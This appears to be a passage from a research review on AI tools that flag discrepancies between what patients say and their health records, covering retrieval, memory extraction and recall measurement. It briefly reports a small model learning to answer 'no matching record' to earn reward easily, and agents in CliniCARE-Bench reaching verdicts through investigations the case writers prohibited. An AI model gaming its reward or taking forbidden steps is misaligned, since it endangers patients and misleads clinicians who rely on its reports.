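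The best system that Lee and colleagues tested could search repeatedly and run its own code. It answered 50% of 2,931 questions correctly, but only 14% of those about medications. One question was how many times a patient had been prescribed famotidine, a drug for stomach acid, during the last hospital visit. The model retrieved all 77 of the patient's MedicationRequests and wrote a program to look for famotidine in the field medicationCodeableConcept, which contains the drug's name in the lisinopril example above.

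This hospital's records stored drug names in separate Medication resources, which each MedicationRequest pointed to through a field called medicationReference. The model never looked up the resource that held the drug's name, so the program found no famotidine and the model answered zero when the correct answer was one. Lee and colleagues class this as an error of interpretation because the model had retrieved the right prescriptions.

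In a discrepancy detector, the same mistake could cause two errors. If the patient said she takes famotidine, the detector would report an information gap that doesn't exist. If she said she had stopped it, the detector would find no prescription that conflicts with her statement and could miss a real discrepancy.

Newer models still make this mistake. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 424 questions from the same benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash answered 52% correctly, and GLM-5, a large open-weight model, answered 59%. Training on the benchmark raised the accuracy of a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 20% to 77%, and most of its remaining failures involved following references such as the one to famotidine. Early in training, Qwen3-8B learned to answer that no matching record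 existed because this was the easiest way to earn a reward, a habit that would be dangerous in a discrepancy detector.

Ordinary software can prevent the famotidine error. A program that builds a summary of the record can follow every reference and write each drug's name beside its prescription before passing the summary to the model.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) argues that omissions like this deserve more attention than invented facts. If a tool states that a patient takes clopidogrel, it can link to the prescription so that a doctor can check the claim. If the tool never retrieved the patient's penicillin allergy, there is no claim to check. To find the omission, the doctor would have to read the whole record, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

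In an ongoing study, the lead author had interviewed eight clinicians about such tools. All eight raised invented facts as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until asked. Omissions are also easy to overlook in a discrepancy detector. Its flags can cite the entries they are based on, but when it raises no flag, a clinician can't tell whether it compared the patient's statement with the right entry or never received that entry.

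Roberts and colleagues know of no large study of the effects of omissions in clinical AI tools. There is better evidence that omissions are common. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 508 questions about the notes of 68 Stanford patients. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, and its answers included 78% of the facts in clinician-checked reference answers. In a sample of answers from across the models, the record supported 99.2% of the stated facts.

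The 78% may somewhat overstate how much the models omitted. Clinicians can disagree about which facts belong in an answer, and Cahoon and colleagues found that using a single reference answer understates what models can do. The test also used free-text notes, which are harder to search than coded entries. Still, the large gap between the two figures supports Roberts and colleagues' view that omission is now the more common failure.

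Even when a model retrieves a fact from the record, it may not report it. In one *PhysicianBench* (2026) task, Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved a relevant diagnosis code, left it out of its output and settled on the wrong diagnosis.

The argument is weaker for coded entries than for notes. A program can check that every allergy in a structured record is in the summary, without anyone reading the rest of the record. It can't do that for an allergy that a doctor mentioned only in a note, and it can't show whether the model used an entry that is in the summary.

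### Showing status and age

Models do not always correctly interpret the status of an entry in a health record. Cuturrufo and colleagues asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, about lab results and procedures in edited records from 74 real hospital patients. Each got about 63% of the tasks entirely right. When the prompt also explained how to treat every status, Luna reached 97% and Terra 99%.

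Without the explanation, about two thirds of the failures came from cases where the record held too little evidence to decide. The two models recognised this in 1 of 296 attempts, compared with all 296 when they had the explanation. The benchmark has its own rules for what each status proves, so some of the original answers may have been defensible. But a developer also has rules in mind, and writing them down takes little effort. For prescriptions, the prompt could explain that "active" means the order still stands, "on-hold" means it is paused, and "entered-in-error" means the model should ignore the entry.

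An incomplete explanation can increase errors. In a separate test with synthetic patients, Cuturrufo and colleagues gave Luna a note that covered only some of the rules for test results. Luna wrongly labelled the claim as supported in 15 of 32 cases that lacked enough evidence, compared with 3 of 32 when it received an irrelevant note of the same length.

Old entries cause a similar problem. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a paper from outside medicine, describes an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led models to abandon correct answers. Larger models did better if the text stated when the old evidence stopped applying. For a prescription, that would mean giving an end date where the record has one.

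### The Verily summary

Pugh and colleagues condensed each patient's record into a summary of about 1,100 to 1,600 tokens and gave the detector the whole summary for every comparison, which removed the need to search the record. The summary covers active and resolved conditions, drugs, allergies, procedures and the latest value of relevant tests and vital signs. One patient's summary lists 33 conditions, 9 drugs, 45 procedures and 6 care plan activities in about 1,100 tokens. Most entries have a date, and each has a code that the detector can cite, so a clinician can trace a flag to its source.

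This short summary gives only the latest blood pressure, so the detector can't check a patient's remark that her readings have been creeping up since spring. It also uses only coded entries. If a doctor told her to stop lisinopril but recorded this only in a note, the detector would find a contradiction and miss the explanation.

Pugh and colleagues describe a rule under which the detector should trust a two-year-old medication list less, but trust an allergy entry fully however old it is. This makes sense, since people change drugs far more often than they lose allergies, and wrongly dismissing an allergy can be fatal. However, the published prompt only tells the model to consider how fresh the data are, because older records may be out of date. It doesn't include an exception for allergies, so the model had to make that distinction itself, and the study doesn't test how reliably it did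 so.

Instructing a model to give less weight to old prescriptions could also cause missed flags. The patient in the lisinopril example has an active prescription for clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots. It was written 13 months before the conversation. If she said she had stopped taking it, a model might treat the entry as outdated and raise no flag, although stopping clopidogrel can be dangerous for someone with heart disease. It would be safer to instruct the model to flag the conflict anyway and mention the age of the entry.

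The summary could make this easier by stating in words how old the order is and separating what was ordered from what the patient takes. For the man in the opening case, a line might read: "Amlodipine 5 mg, one tablet daily. Order active, last renewed 14 months ago. No report of whether he takes it." Pugh and colleagues didn't compare ways of showing an order's age, so it is unclear how many missed flags this wording would prevent.

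## Extracting what the patient said and comparing it with the record

Besides the condensed record, the comparison needs the patient's own statements, which may be spread across months of messages, most of them about step counts and walking routes. Assistants usually handle long conversations by keeping a memory, a set of short notes about the user that software later adds to the model's input. The usual way of maintaining these notes is unsafe for health information.

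### How ordinary memory hides a conflict

General-purpose memory systems replace older statements with newer ones to keep their picture of the user consistent. This works for facts people know reliably, such as their address. But if such a system holds the note "takes amlodipine", copied from the health record, and the man from the opening case mentions that he stopped, the system changes the note to "no longer takes amlodipine". The notes are consistent again, but nothing in them shows that his doctor still thinks he is on treatment. Similarly, if a patient says she isn't allergic to anything, the system could erase a documented penicillin allergy from its notes.

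In *MedGraph*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) inspected 150 wrong answers that five memory systems gave to questions about long simulated conversations between patients and doctors. One of the systems, Mem0, overwrites or discards earlier notes. In 24 of the 150 cases, the notes that reached the model were out of date or left the patient's current state unclear. In 18, they lacked a safety fact that the answer depended on. One system had recorded an allergy to co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic, but left it out when answering a later question about antibiotics.

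In 108 cases, the notes included another person's health information, such as a father's medication. That count is high partly because two thirds of the sessions in each history were distractors about general health or other people's care. But real patients also talk about their relatives, and a detector that mistook a father's drug for the patient's would report an information gap that doesn't exist.

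### The two-store design

Pugh and colleagues' system stores what the patient has said separately from the health record. Neither can change the other, so any conflict between them remains.

The system starts with extraction. GPT-4o receives the conversation, the date of the session and the memories already in the patient's store, each with an ID. It returns a list of changes:

- an insert adds a memory and gives it a category (preference, health, lifestyle, medication or fact)
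- an update replaces the text of an existing memory
- a delete removes a memory and gives a reason

The prompt also tells the model how to divide information between memories. Each fact that doesn't depend on the patient's current goal, such as owning exercise equipment, gets its own memory. Information that changes over time goes into one memory per topic, which the model rewrites to keep it current. For example, a single memory holds a patient's step goal, target days, confidence and current obstacles. Each notable event, such as an illness, gets its own dated memory.

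Software then passes each new or rewritten memory to a second GPT-4o prompt, together with the summary of the record. The prompt instructs the model to check first whether the memory has any specific clinical relevance, and to stop if it has none. Otherwise, the model compares the memory with the record and returns one of the four classes, a severity grade, a confidence score between 0 and 1, the codes of the record entries it considered and a short justification.

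In symbols, the process looks like this:

```
Δ(t) = extract(M(t−1), c(t))
M(t) = M(t−1) after the changes in Δ(t)
d(m) = compare(m, R), for each memory m that Δ(t) inserts or updates
```

Here t is the number of times the extractor has run, and c(t) is the conversation it receives on run t. M(t−1) and M(t) are the sets of memories in the patient's store before and after that run. Δ(t) is the list of inserts, updates and deletes. R is the summary of the health record, m is a single memory, and d(m) is the result for that memory, including its class and justification.

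In one published result, a patient with a recurring sinus problem expected a prescription for amoxicillin the next day and mentioned having no allergies. The model flagged this as an information gap of medium severity, with a confidence of 0.95. In its justification, the model cited the record's entry for chronic sinusitis and an old amoxicillin prescription with the status "stopped", and wrote that the record showed neither the flare-up nor the expected prescription. A clinician might not find this flag very useful, since the record can't contain a prescription that nobody has written yet. The justification also doesn't mention the patient's remark about allergies. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so a clinician would want to know whether the model had checked that remark against the record.

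Keeping the patient's statements and the health record in separate stores protects the record from being overwritten by those statements, but the extractor can still overwrite what the patient said earlier. An update in April replaces the text of a memory saved in March, although the prompt asks the model to include a brief history of what changed.

### A stopped drug and a peanut butter bar

Pugh and colleagues published one success and one failure in enough detail to follow each from start to finish.

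| Stage | Stopped drug | Peanut allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's statement | She stopped lisinopril a few days ago because she thinks it was making her dizzy | Some peanut butter bars look good for a quick boost, and he isn't allergic to anything major |
| Expected memory | Stopped lisinopril, believing that it caused dizziness | Is considering a peanut butter protein bar and reports no major allergies |
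| Extracted memory | Stopped lisinopril a few days ago due to dizziness, reported 21 August 2019 | Is considering a snack, like a protein bar, for energy on walks |
| Entry in the record | Lisinopril 10 mg, active | Allergy to peanuts, active |
| Result | Contradiction, high severity | No clinical relevance: a routine snack preference |

In the lisinopril case, the extractor kept the drug's name and the fact that the patient had stopped taking it, which were all the comparison needed. It also kept the timing, but it recorded her reason as "due to dizziness", which no longer shows that she blamed the drug. The comparison was easy because the prompt gives, as an example of a contradiction, a patient who claims to have stopped a drug that the record still lists as active.

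The same sentence of the prompt also gives the example of a patient who denies a documented allergy, so the model would probably have caught the peanut case too if the denial had reached it. But the extractor had dropped both "peanut butter" and the denial. The comparison model received a memory about a protein bar and a record listing a peanut allergy, and did not connect them. Its answer was reasonable given that memory. Either lost detail might have been enough for a flag.

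### Why the extractor loses such details

In the notation above, R appears only in the last line, so the extractor runs without the record and has no information showing that peanuts matter to this patient. For most people, "a snack, like a protein bar" would be a fair summary of the message.

The extraction prompt doesn't help much. Its examples of facts to keep separate are exercise equipment, job routines, exercise habits, preferences, favourite places and coping strategies. It doesn't mention allergies, and it describes the medication category as over-the-counter drugs and supplements, which leaves out prescriptions. It also instructs the model to summarise trends instead of listing individual data points. Summarising is sensible for step counts, but it could turn two missed doses of a blood thinner into "usually takes her tablets". In another of the test cases, the extractor merged a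 remark about taking medication into a broader lifestyle memory and lost the name of the drug.

Pugh and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how fully the extractor had captured each of the 951 expected memories. The extractor captured 25.2% in full and 44.7% in part, and missed 30.1%. The researchers count partial captures as successes, which gives an average recall of 70.8% per patient. The peanut memory would probably count as a success because it includes the planned snack. Many partial captures are harmless, such as when the extractor replaces an old step goal with the current one, but the measure counts them the same as dangerous ones.

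Extraction recall tended to be lower for patients with longer conversations (the correlation was −0.46), which is a concern for a service that people use for years. The newer GPT-5.4 captured more memories in full (31.2% against 26.2%, averaged across patients), but its overall recall was slightly lower, at 67.4%. Both models rarely invented anything. Information lost during extraction explains most of the drop in detection that Pugh and colleagues measured when they ran the two steps together.

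Commercial AI scribes, which write a clinical note from a recorded consultation, have a similar weakness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three of these products, which had no access to patient records. Language models then checked the 565 resulting notes. Failures with allergies and medication lists were the largest group, with 111 of the 618 confirmed findings. Those 111 came to about 47 distinct errors after removing repeats. In one consultation, the patient answered a question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status.

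Some of the scribes' errors would instead make a discrepancy detector flag conflicts that the patient never reported. For example, when a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the allergy question, one product recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Fox and colleagues show that the total number of errors depends heavily on how strict the checker is. The errors they counted seem to be real, though, since a physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 and an outside clinician upheld all 12 others that they reviewed.

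### Ways to keep the detail

One remedy is to show the extractor the patient's allergies and active drugs. With a peanut allergy in the prompt, "peanut butter" would be hard to overlook. Pugh and colleagues didn't test this. The drawback is that, as with the answer key, a model given the record may fill in a drug name that the patient never gave. The patient's store would then contain a guess based on the record, and the two accounts would no longer be independent.

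Keeping the patient's own words beside each memory would make such guesses easier to spot. *PIA* (2026) describes a memory system for a consumer health agent, already in production, that returns each item with the user's original words, the time of the event and the time the user mentioned it. A clinician could then see that the patient had never named the drug.

A developer could also send the patient's messages directly to the comparison step, alongside the extracted memories. Each message would need a few earlier turns for context, because a reply like "yes, I stopped it" is unclear on its own. The Verily test contained 2,296 patient turns, or about 88 per patient, so the extra computing would be modest. The main drawback would probably be more false alarms, since much more small talk would reach the comparison model.

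The evidence for using raw conversation is indirect and somewhat mixed. In *BioMem* (2026), a model answered 325 medical questions better with the complete conversation than with any of four memory methods. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage only when the history contained nothing but the patient's own sessions. In that case, a model given the full conversation answered 51.6% of questions correctly, compared with 42.2% for a method that retrieved similar passages. After the researchers mixed in general health queries and questions about relatives, the scores were 38.8% and 40.8%. This added material should affect a discrepancy detector less, because the detector has to check only the newest messages, not search a year of them.

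The health company Hippocratic AI already uses something close to parallel checking in its phone agent, Polaris. More than thirty supervisor models assist the main model, and their tasks include detecting when a patient has stopped taking a drug. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports a medication error rate of 3.1% for the main model alone and 0.01% for the whole system. These are the company's own figures, and they cover medication errors in general, so they don't show what share of discrepancies the system catches.

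For allergies, fixed rules may be enough to catch many of the worst misses. A program could search every message for words related to the patient's documented allergies and send any match to the comparison step, regardless of what the extractor found. "Peanut" appeared in both the patient's message and the record, so even a crude search would have found it. A rule could also flag any message containing "allergic" or "allergy" when the record lists an allergy. The program would need lists of related names, such as amoxicillin for a penicillin allergy or satay for a peanut allergy, and it would still miss brand names that nobody had added.

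Nobody seems to have tested such rules in a discrepancy detector, but Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea. Their memory system never deletes allergies, contraindications or other safety facts, and it shows the model the full list with every question. It also adds the original dialogue that the best-matching notes came from. It averaged 51.9% accuracy across six types of question, compared with 41.4% for the best of five older systems.

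In one comparison, they removed the safety list, the original dialogue and the linked history of each drug or diagnosis together. Average accuracy fell from 49.8% to 43.6%. On questions that depend on a patient's own constraints, such as allergies, it fell much further, from 33.3% to 19.2%. Because all three were removed at once, the experiment can't show how much of the decline was due to the safety list. The system has no health record and builds the safety list only from the conversation, so an allergy that the extractor misses never gets onto the list.

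The allergy rule is probably the best place to start, because it takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on a model flagging a remark about a snack as important.

### Asking about each drug

An assistant can also ask patients directly about their drugs. *A conversational artificial intelligence agent for medication reconciliation and review*, published in 2025, presents a voice agent for this called AMREC. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B first converts each prescription on the patient's list into 18 standard elements. The voice agent then goes through the list with the patient, corrects entries that don't match and asks about any other drugs.

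The model correctly extracted 98.3% of prescription elements from the list, but this figure doesn't measure how many discrepancies the agent found in conversation. If errors were independent, all 18 elements would be correct in about 73% of prescriptions (0.983 to the power of 18). Errors probably cluster in awkward prescriptions, so the true share is likely to be higher. In user testing, the agent was able to confirm, correct, remove and add drugs, but that doesn't show how often it would miss a discrepancy.

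Asking patients about each drug on their list covers drugs they would never bring up. Most patients in the MedTrue trial had a drug on their list that they no longer took, and a system that only listens would probably miss many of those drugs. Asking also makes extraction easier. If the agent asks a patient whether she still takes lisinopril and she answers "no", the software can link her answer directly to the lisinopril entry.

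But going through a dozen drugs takes time, and someone who opened a coaching app to talk about walking won't want to do it every week. The answers also become outdated. If the man in the opening case had confirmed his amlodipine a month ago, the agent would have no reason to doubt it now. Going through a drug list also would not have revealed the plan to eat a peanut butter bar.

Patients may also interrupt a spoken question. Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026), in *When Patients Cut In*, simulated follow-up calls after cataract surgery with four fast models of the kind that voice agents use. In some trials, the simulated patient said "no" before the agent had finished asking about redness, and in others the patient changed the subject. The agent failed to ask the required question properly in 0% to 83.3% of interrupted calls, depending on the model and the type of interruption.

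Ellis and colleagues reviewed 35 real calls and found that the patient and agent talked over each other during a safety-critical part of 20 of them, although mostly in the mildest way. Patients may interrupt a medication check because every question has the same form, and a patient who has said "yes" six times may say it again before hearing the seventh drug's name. Software could reduce this risk by keeping a checklist of the drugs and repeating any question that the patient interrupted.

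Listening in the background avoids these problems and takes none of the patient's time. No study seems to have compared the two approaches on the same patients, but in principle they work well together. A service could go through the whole list when a patient joins and again every few months, and listen for changes in between. It could also ask a single question when a remark is unclear, such as which of his three morning tablets the man stopped taking.

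### Misheard names and answers

A voice agent can also lose information before extraction begins, when speech recognition turns the patient's words into text. Developers usually measure recognition errors by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Behling (2026) points out in *MedWER* that a transcript can be 95% correct and still replace one drug with another. In a set of mock primary care consultations, medical terms made up only 2.7% of the words, so errors in them barely affected the overall rate.

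Behling therefore calculated a separate error rate for medical terms. On recordings of accented English with real drug names, small general-purpose models had an error rate of 22% to 24% overall, but 31% to 34% on medical terms. MedASR, a model trained on doctors' dictation, had an error rate of 18.6% on medical terms. The medical-term rates cover diagnoses and symptoms as well as drugs. The models ran with basic settings, so a good commercial system should do better. *WER is Unaware* (2025) similarly found that, in conversations with patients, word error rate correlated poorly with clinicians' ratings of how much the errors mattered.

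Mukherjee and colleagues report that, on real phone calls, a leading commercial speech recogniser got 4.2% of drug names and numbers wrong, while Hippocratic AI's got 0.5% wrong. Hippocratic AI's recogniser uses the earlier conversation and the patient's details, including the names of known drugs. It also made fewer errors on one-word replies such as "no", which a recogniser can transcribe as "now". A second model checks these replies, which cut their error rate from 2.4% to 0.2%.

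An agent that goes through a drug list relies heavily on one-word replies. If it had a 2.4% chance of mishearing each of 12 answers, and the errors were independent, it would mishear at least one answer from about a quarter of patients. If the chance were 0.2%, it would mishear at least one answer from about 2% of patients.

A misheard drug name can hide a discrepancy. If the recogniser turns "lisinopril" into the name of another drug, the detector looks up the wrong entry and doesn't flag the active prescription for lisinopril. Giving the recogniser the patient's drug list should prevent many such errors, but it carries the same risk as giving the list to the extractor. A patient might mention a new drug that sounds like one on the list, and the recogniser could write down the familiar name, making an information gap look like agreement. Polaris asks the patient to confirm a drug name when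 recognition is uncertain or the name doesn't fit the context, but a familiar name would fit.

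## Measuring recall on safety-critical discrepancies

The peanut allergy is easy to score as a missed flag because the detector raised no flags. Scoring is harder when a detector flags something else the patient said, or cites the right entry in the record but describes the discrepancy incorrectly. Researchers have to decide which of these cases count as finding the discrepancy, and their choice can change recall a great deal.

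### What counts as finding a discrepancy

Suppose the patient who stopped lisinopril because of dizziness also mentions that she has started taking vitamin D. Her record lists lisinopril as active and doesn't mention vitamin D. Researchers could apply any of these tests, which run from lenient to strict:

| Test | What the detector must do | A flag that is just good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | Raise at least one flag in the session | Takes vitamin D, which the record doesn't mention |
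| Right entry | Raise a flag that cites a correct entry in the record | Dizzy on lisinopril, so the dose may be too high |
| Right problem | Name the discrepancy and propose a suitable action | Has stopped lisinopril, but the order is still active; ask her doctor to review it |

The flag about dizziness cites the correct prescription, but a doctor who relied on it might lower the dose of a drug the patient no longer takes.

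Models make errors like this. Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, matched health questions with real, de-identified records and had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash answer them. One question was about possible bronchitis, and the record listed a history of blood clots and a combined contraceptive pill, which raises the risk of clots. The model mentioned both as reasons to see a doctor in person, but it didn't point out that the patient perhaps shouldn't be taking the pill. In a similar example from Cuturrufo and colleagues, a model found and cited an HPV vaccination with the status "not-done", then called the evidence conflicting, although the entry refuted the claim.

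A detector can also score well on the any-flag test by flagging too much. If it flagged every message, it would have perfect any-flag recall. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a benchmark for patient-specific drug warnings, has 17 categories of risk. A model that flagged all 17 for every patient would likewise score 100% on naming the right risk, but it would be clinically useless.

An AI agent may reach a correct verdict through a bad process. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 real patient cases. For some agents, up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly prohibited.

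Pugh and colleagues measure the Verily detector's safety recall with the any-flag test, as the share of safety-critical scenarios in which it raises any flag during the session. A flag counts even if the detector doesn't identify the case as dangerous. The study's formal description lists a safety-critical label among the outputs, but the published prompt has no instruction to produce one, and the sample result contains only a severity grade. The detector could therefore have high safety recall and still grade many dangerous cases as low severity.

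### Results of the Verily test

Pugh and colleagues first tested the detector on their 243 planted discrepancies by giving it perfect memories from the answer key, so errors could only come from the comparison with the record. They then ran the full pipeline, in which the detector received whatever GPT-4o had extracted from the conversations.

The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Bracketed ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how much a figure could vary by chance with another set of similar cases.

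| Measure | Perfect memories | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (any flag) | 205 of 243, 84.4% (79.8–88.9%) | 172 of 243, 70.8% (65.0–76.5%) |
| Right entry | 186 of 243, 76.5% (71.2–81.9%) | 152 of 243, 62.6% (56.4–68.7%) |
| Safety recall (any flag) | 72 of 83, 86.7% (79.5–94.0%) | 63 of 83, 75.9% (66.3–84.3%) |

The full pipeline missed 20 of the 83 safety-critical cases, or about one in four. This result is the better guide to real use because a deployed system has no answer key.

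The detector missed 11 safety-critical cases even with perfect memories. Extraction can't explain these misses, because the prompt contained both an accurate memory of the patient's statement and the summary of the record. Newer models also overlook information they are given. *RxEval* (2026), a benchmark for recommending drugs, describes cases in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored a documented allergy or a drug the patient was already taking.

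The detector was only slightly better at finding safety-critical discrepancies than others. With perfect memories, it found 86.7% of the cases labelled safety-critical and 83.1% of the rest (133 of 160). It also found similar shares of low-severity (84.0%), medium-severity (83.1%) and high-severity cases (86.8%).

In 19 cases with perfect memories, the detector raised a flag but cited none of the expected entries. Pugh and colleagues reviewed all 19 and found that each flag identified the correct concern but cited a related entry, such as the diagnosis instead of the drug that treats it. The right-entry test was too strict for these cases. It may have been too lenient for the 186 flags that did cite an expected entry, since some of them could resemble the flag about dizziness. The researchers don't report reviewing those flags. Nobody has applied the right-problem test to this detector, so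 its score on that test with perfect memories could be anything up to 84.4%.

### Detections lost in extraction

The detection rate fell by 13.6 percentage points (confidence interval 8.6 to 18.9) when the detector used extracted memories instead of perfect ones. Pugh and colleagues call this drop an error cascade, because a mistake in extraction causes another in detection. With extracted memories, the detector missed 39 cases that it had found with perfect memories and found six that it had missed, so the total fell from 205 to 172.

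The losses were about 21 low-severity, 11 medium-severity and 7 high-severity discrepancies. Ten were safety-critical, and in each the extractor had missed the relevant clinical detail, as it did with the peanut allergy. One of the six gains must also have been safety-critical, because the safety-critical total fell by only nine, from 72 to 63.

The gains are surprising, because extracted memories usually contain less than the answer key. Pugh and colleagues attribute them to the extractor's wording, which sometimes differed from the answer key's and triggered a flag. If so, some of the detector's results depend on small differences in how a memory is worded.

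The full pipeline detected 70.8% of the planted discrepancies. This happens to equal the average recall for memories in the previous section, but that recall was measured on expected memories, most of them about ordinary coaching matters.

The extractor did worse with longer conversations, but the detection rate showed no such decline. Its correlation with the number of patient messages was 0.12. Pugh and colleagues conclude that detection stays consistent as a patient's history grows, but 26 patients are too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.28 to 0.48, so a modest decline is still possible.

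### Results by type of entry

Detection varied much more by type of entry than by severity. Many scenarios involve more than one type, so the counts by type add up to more than 243.

| Type of entry | Scenarios | Found with perfect memories | Found by full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 6 | 6 (100%) | 4 (66.7%) |
| Immunisation | 25 | 25 (100%) | 23 (92.0%) |
| Prescription | 92 | 82 (89.1%) | 71 (77.2%) |
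| Diagnosis | 121 | 104 (86.0%) | 90 (74.4%) |
| Test result or vital sign | 28 | 23 (82.1%) | 16 (57.1%) |
| Procedure | 32 | 24 (75.0%) | 21 (65.6%) |
| Care plan | 60 | 40 (66.7%) | 35 (58.3%) |

The detector did best on statements that are plainly true or false, such as a patient's claim to have had a flu vaccine. Care plans are vaguer. A plan may recommend exercise or a diabetic diet, and deciding whether a remark about skipping lunch conflicts with it takes judgement.

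The prompt may also have lowered the score for care plans. It tells the model to treat step goals and daily routines as irrelevant, even for a patient whose care plan includes exercise, and not to search for tenuous connections. This rule should prevent many needless flags in a coaching app, but a model could easily apply it to a remark that matters.

Extraction lost seven of the 23 detections for test results and vital signs, a larger share than for any other type except allergies. The extraction prompt's instruction to summarise trends might be one reason, because a summary can easily omit a single blood pressure reading.

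The full pipeline also missed 21 of the 92 scenarios that involve prescriptions, the most relevant figure in the table for the man who stopped amlodipine. It suggests that a similar system would miss more than one in five cases like his, although a plain statement that he has stopped a named drug is probably easier to detect than average.

### How many cases a recall figure needs

The perfect score for allergies comes from only six cases. If a detector's true recall is r and the cases are independent, its chance of finding all n of them is r to the power of n. A detector that finds only 54% of allergy conflicts in the long run would still find six out of six about 2.5% of the time. This gives the lower end of the usual 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side:

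```
lower limit when a detector finds all n cases = 0.025^(1/n)

n = 6:    0.025^(1/6)   = 54%
n = 25:   0.025^(1/25)  = 86%
n = 206:  0.025^(1/206) = 98.2%
```

The perfect score for allergies is therefore compatible with a true recall from 54% to 100%. For immunisations, where the score was 25 out of 25, the range is 86% to 100%.

Pugh and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws a new set of cases at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this many times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. The method works reasonably well for 205 hits and 38 misses, but it fails for six hits out of six because every new set also contains only hits, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

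A developer who wants to show that recall is above 95% needs to rule out only lower values, so a one-sided test with a 5% chance of error is enough. This requires at least 59 cases without a miss. If true recall were 95%, the chance of finding all 59 would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8%. With 58 cases it would be 5.1%, just above the limit. If the detector misses one case, the requirement rises to 93 cases. Showing recall above 99% requires 299 cases without a miss.

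With the Verily test's mix of scenarios, getting 59 allergy cases would take about 2,400 scenarios, so it would be much easier to write more allergy cases deliberately. The test can already rule out a safety recall of 95% on cases like these, since the interval with perfect memories has an upper end of 94.0%. Narrowing that interval to plus or minus three points would take about 490 safety-critical cases, roughly six times as many as the test has.

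### Several cases from each patient

These calculations assume that every case is independent, but the 243 scenarios come from 26 patients, or about nine each. Scenarios for the same patient share a record and a style of texting. If the model misreads something in that record, it may miss discrepancies in several scenarios.

A common correction for having several cases from the same patient divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Here m is the number of cases per patient, and ρ runs from 0, if results for the same patient are unrelated, to 1, if they are always the same. Pugh and colleagues don't report ρ. If it were 0.1, their 243 cases would carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Their published intervals almost exactly match the width given by the standard formula for 243 independent cases, so they probably resampled cases rather than patients. The true uncertainty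 is likely to be greater than those intervals suggest.

Cuturrufo and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the results for each patient and then resampling whole patients. They also warn that their intervals don't cover differences between hospitals, between programs that generate synthetic records, or between ways of wording the prompt. For a discrepancy detector, those differences could easily affect the results more than chance does. So the 59 allergy cases should come from 59 patients, ideally with records from several health systems.

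Researchers can also overestimate recall if they tune a system on the cases they use to test it. Kwon and colleagues developed their detector on a fifth of their benchmark and tested it on the rest, and Cuturrufo and colleagues keep the tasks for 34 patients private. Pugh and colleagues don't describe any such separation. If they revised the prompts after seeing which scenarios their detector missed, the detector would probably do somewhat worse on new scenarios.

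### A newer model that flagged less

Pugh and colleagues repeated the whole test with GPT-5.4, a more recent OpenAI model, in both steps. It found fewer discrepancies than GPT-4o on every measure:

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, perfect memories | 84.4% | 73.3% |
| Right entry, perfect memories | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| Safety recall, perfect memories | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| Detection rate, full pipeline | 70.8% | 56.4% |
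| Right entry, full pipeline | 62.6% | 49.8% |
| Safety recall, full pipeline | 75.9% | 66.3% |

With perfect memories, GPT-4o found 27 more of the 243 discrepancies than GPT-5.4, which is unlikely to be chance. The evidence on safety recall is weaker, because GPT-4o found only five more cases, 72 against 67. Even if GPT-4o found every case that GPT-5.4 found and five more, chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in 16, as often as five coin tosses all land the same way.

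Pugh and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as more conservative than GPT-4o because it more often classed a statement as agreement or as irrelevant. They suggest that it gives up some recall for better precision, and they prefer GPT-4o because missing a discrepancy is riskier than a false alarm. But they didn't measure the precision of either model's flags, so it isn't clear that GPT-5.4's flags are more precise.

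GPT-5.4 may have flagged fewer scenarios because it was stricter about following the instruction to ignore routine coaching talk. If so, a revised prompt could recover many of the lost detections. It may also have been right not to flag some scenarios, since no clinician checked that all 243 contain a real discrepancy. Clinicians could settle much of this by reading only the cases on which the two models disagreed.

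GPT-5.4 isn't generally worse at checking medical documents. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) compared models' audits of hospital discharge summaries with clinicians' answers. GPT-5.4 was one of four models in the top group for overall agreement, while GPT-4o scored lower. No model found more than 26% of the cases where a summary left the answer unclear. A detector needs to recognise similar ambiguity when a patient says something like "I'm taking a break from the water tablets".

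Nobody seems to have published results for the Verily test with a model later than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and others. A current model might do much better, but the drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 means developers can't assume it will. Anyone who changes the model in a working detector should rerun the safety-critical cases before patients use it.

### Why the real sessions don't give a false alarm rate

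Specificity is the share of statements without a discrepancy that a system correctly leaves unflagged. To measure it, researchers need statements they know contain no discrepancies. Nearly all of the planted scenarios measure recall, so Pugh and colleagues used the 432 real coaching sessions, where they had planted nothing.

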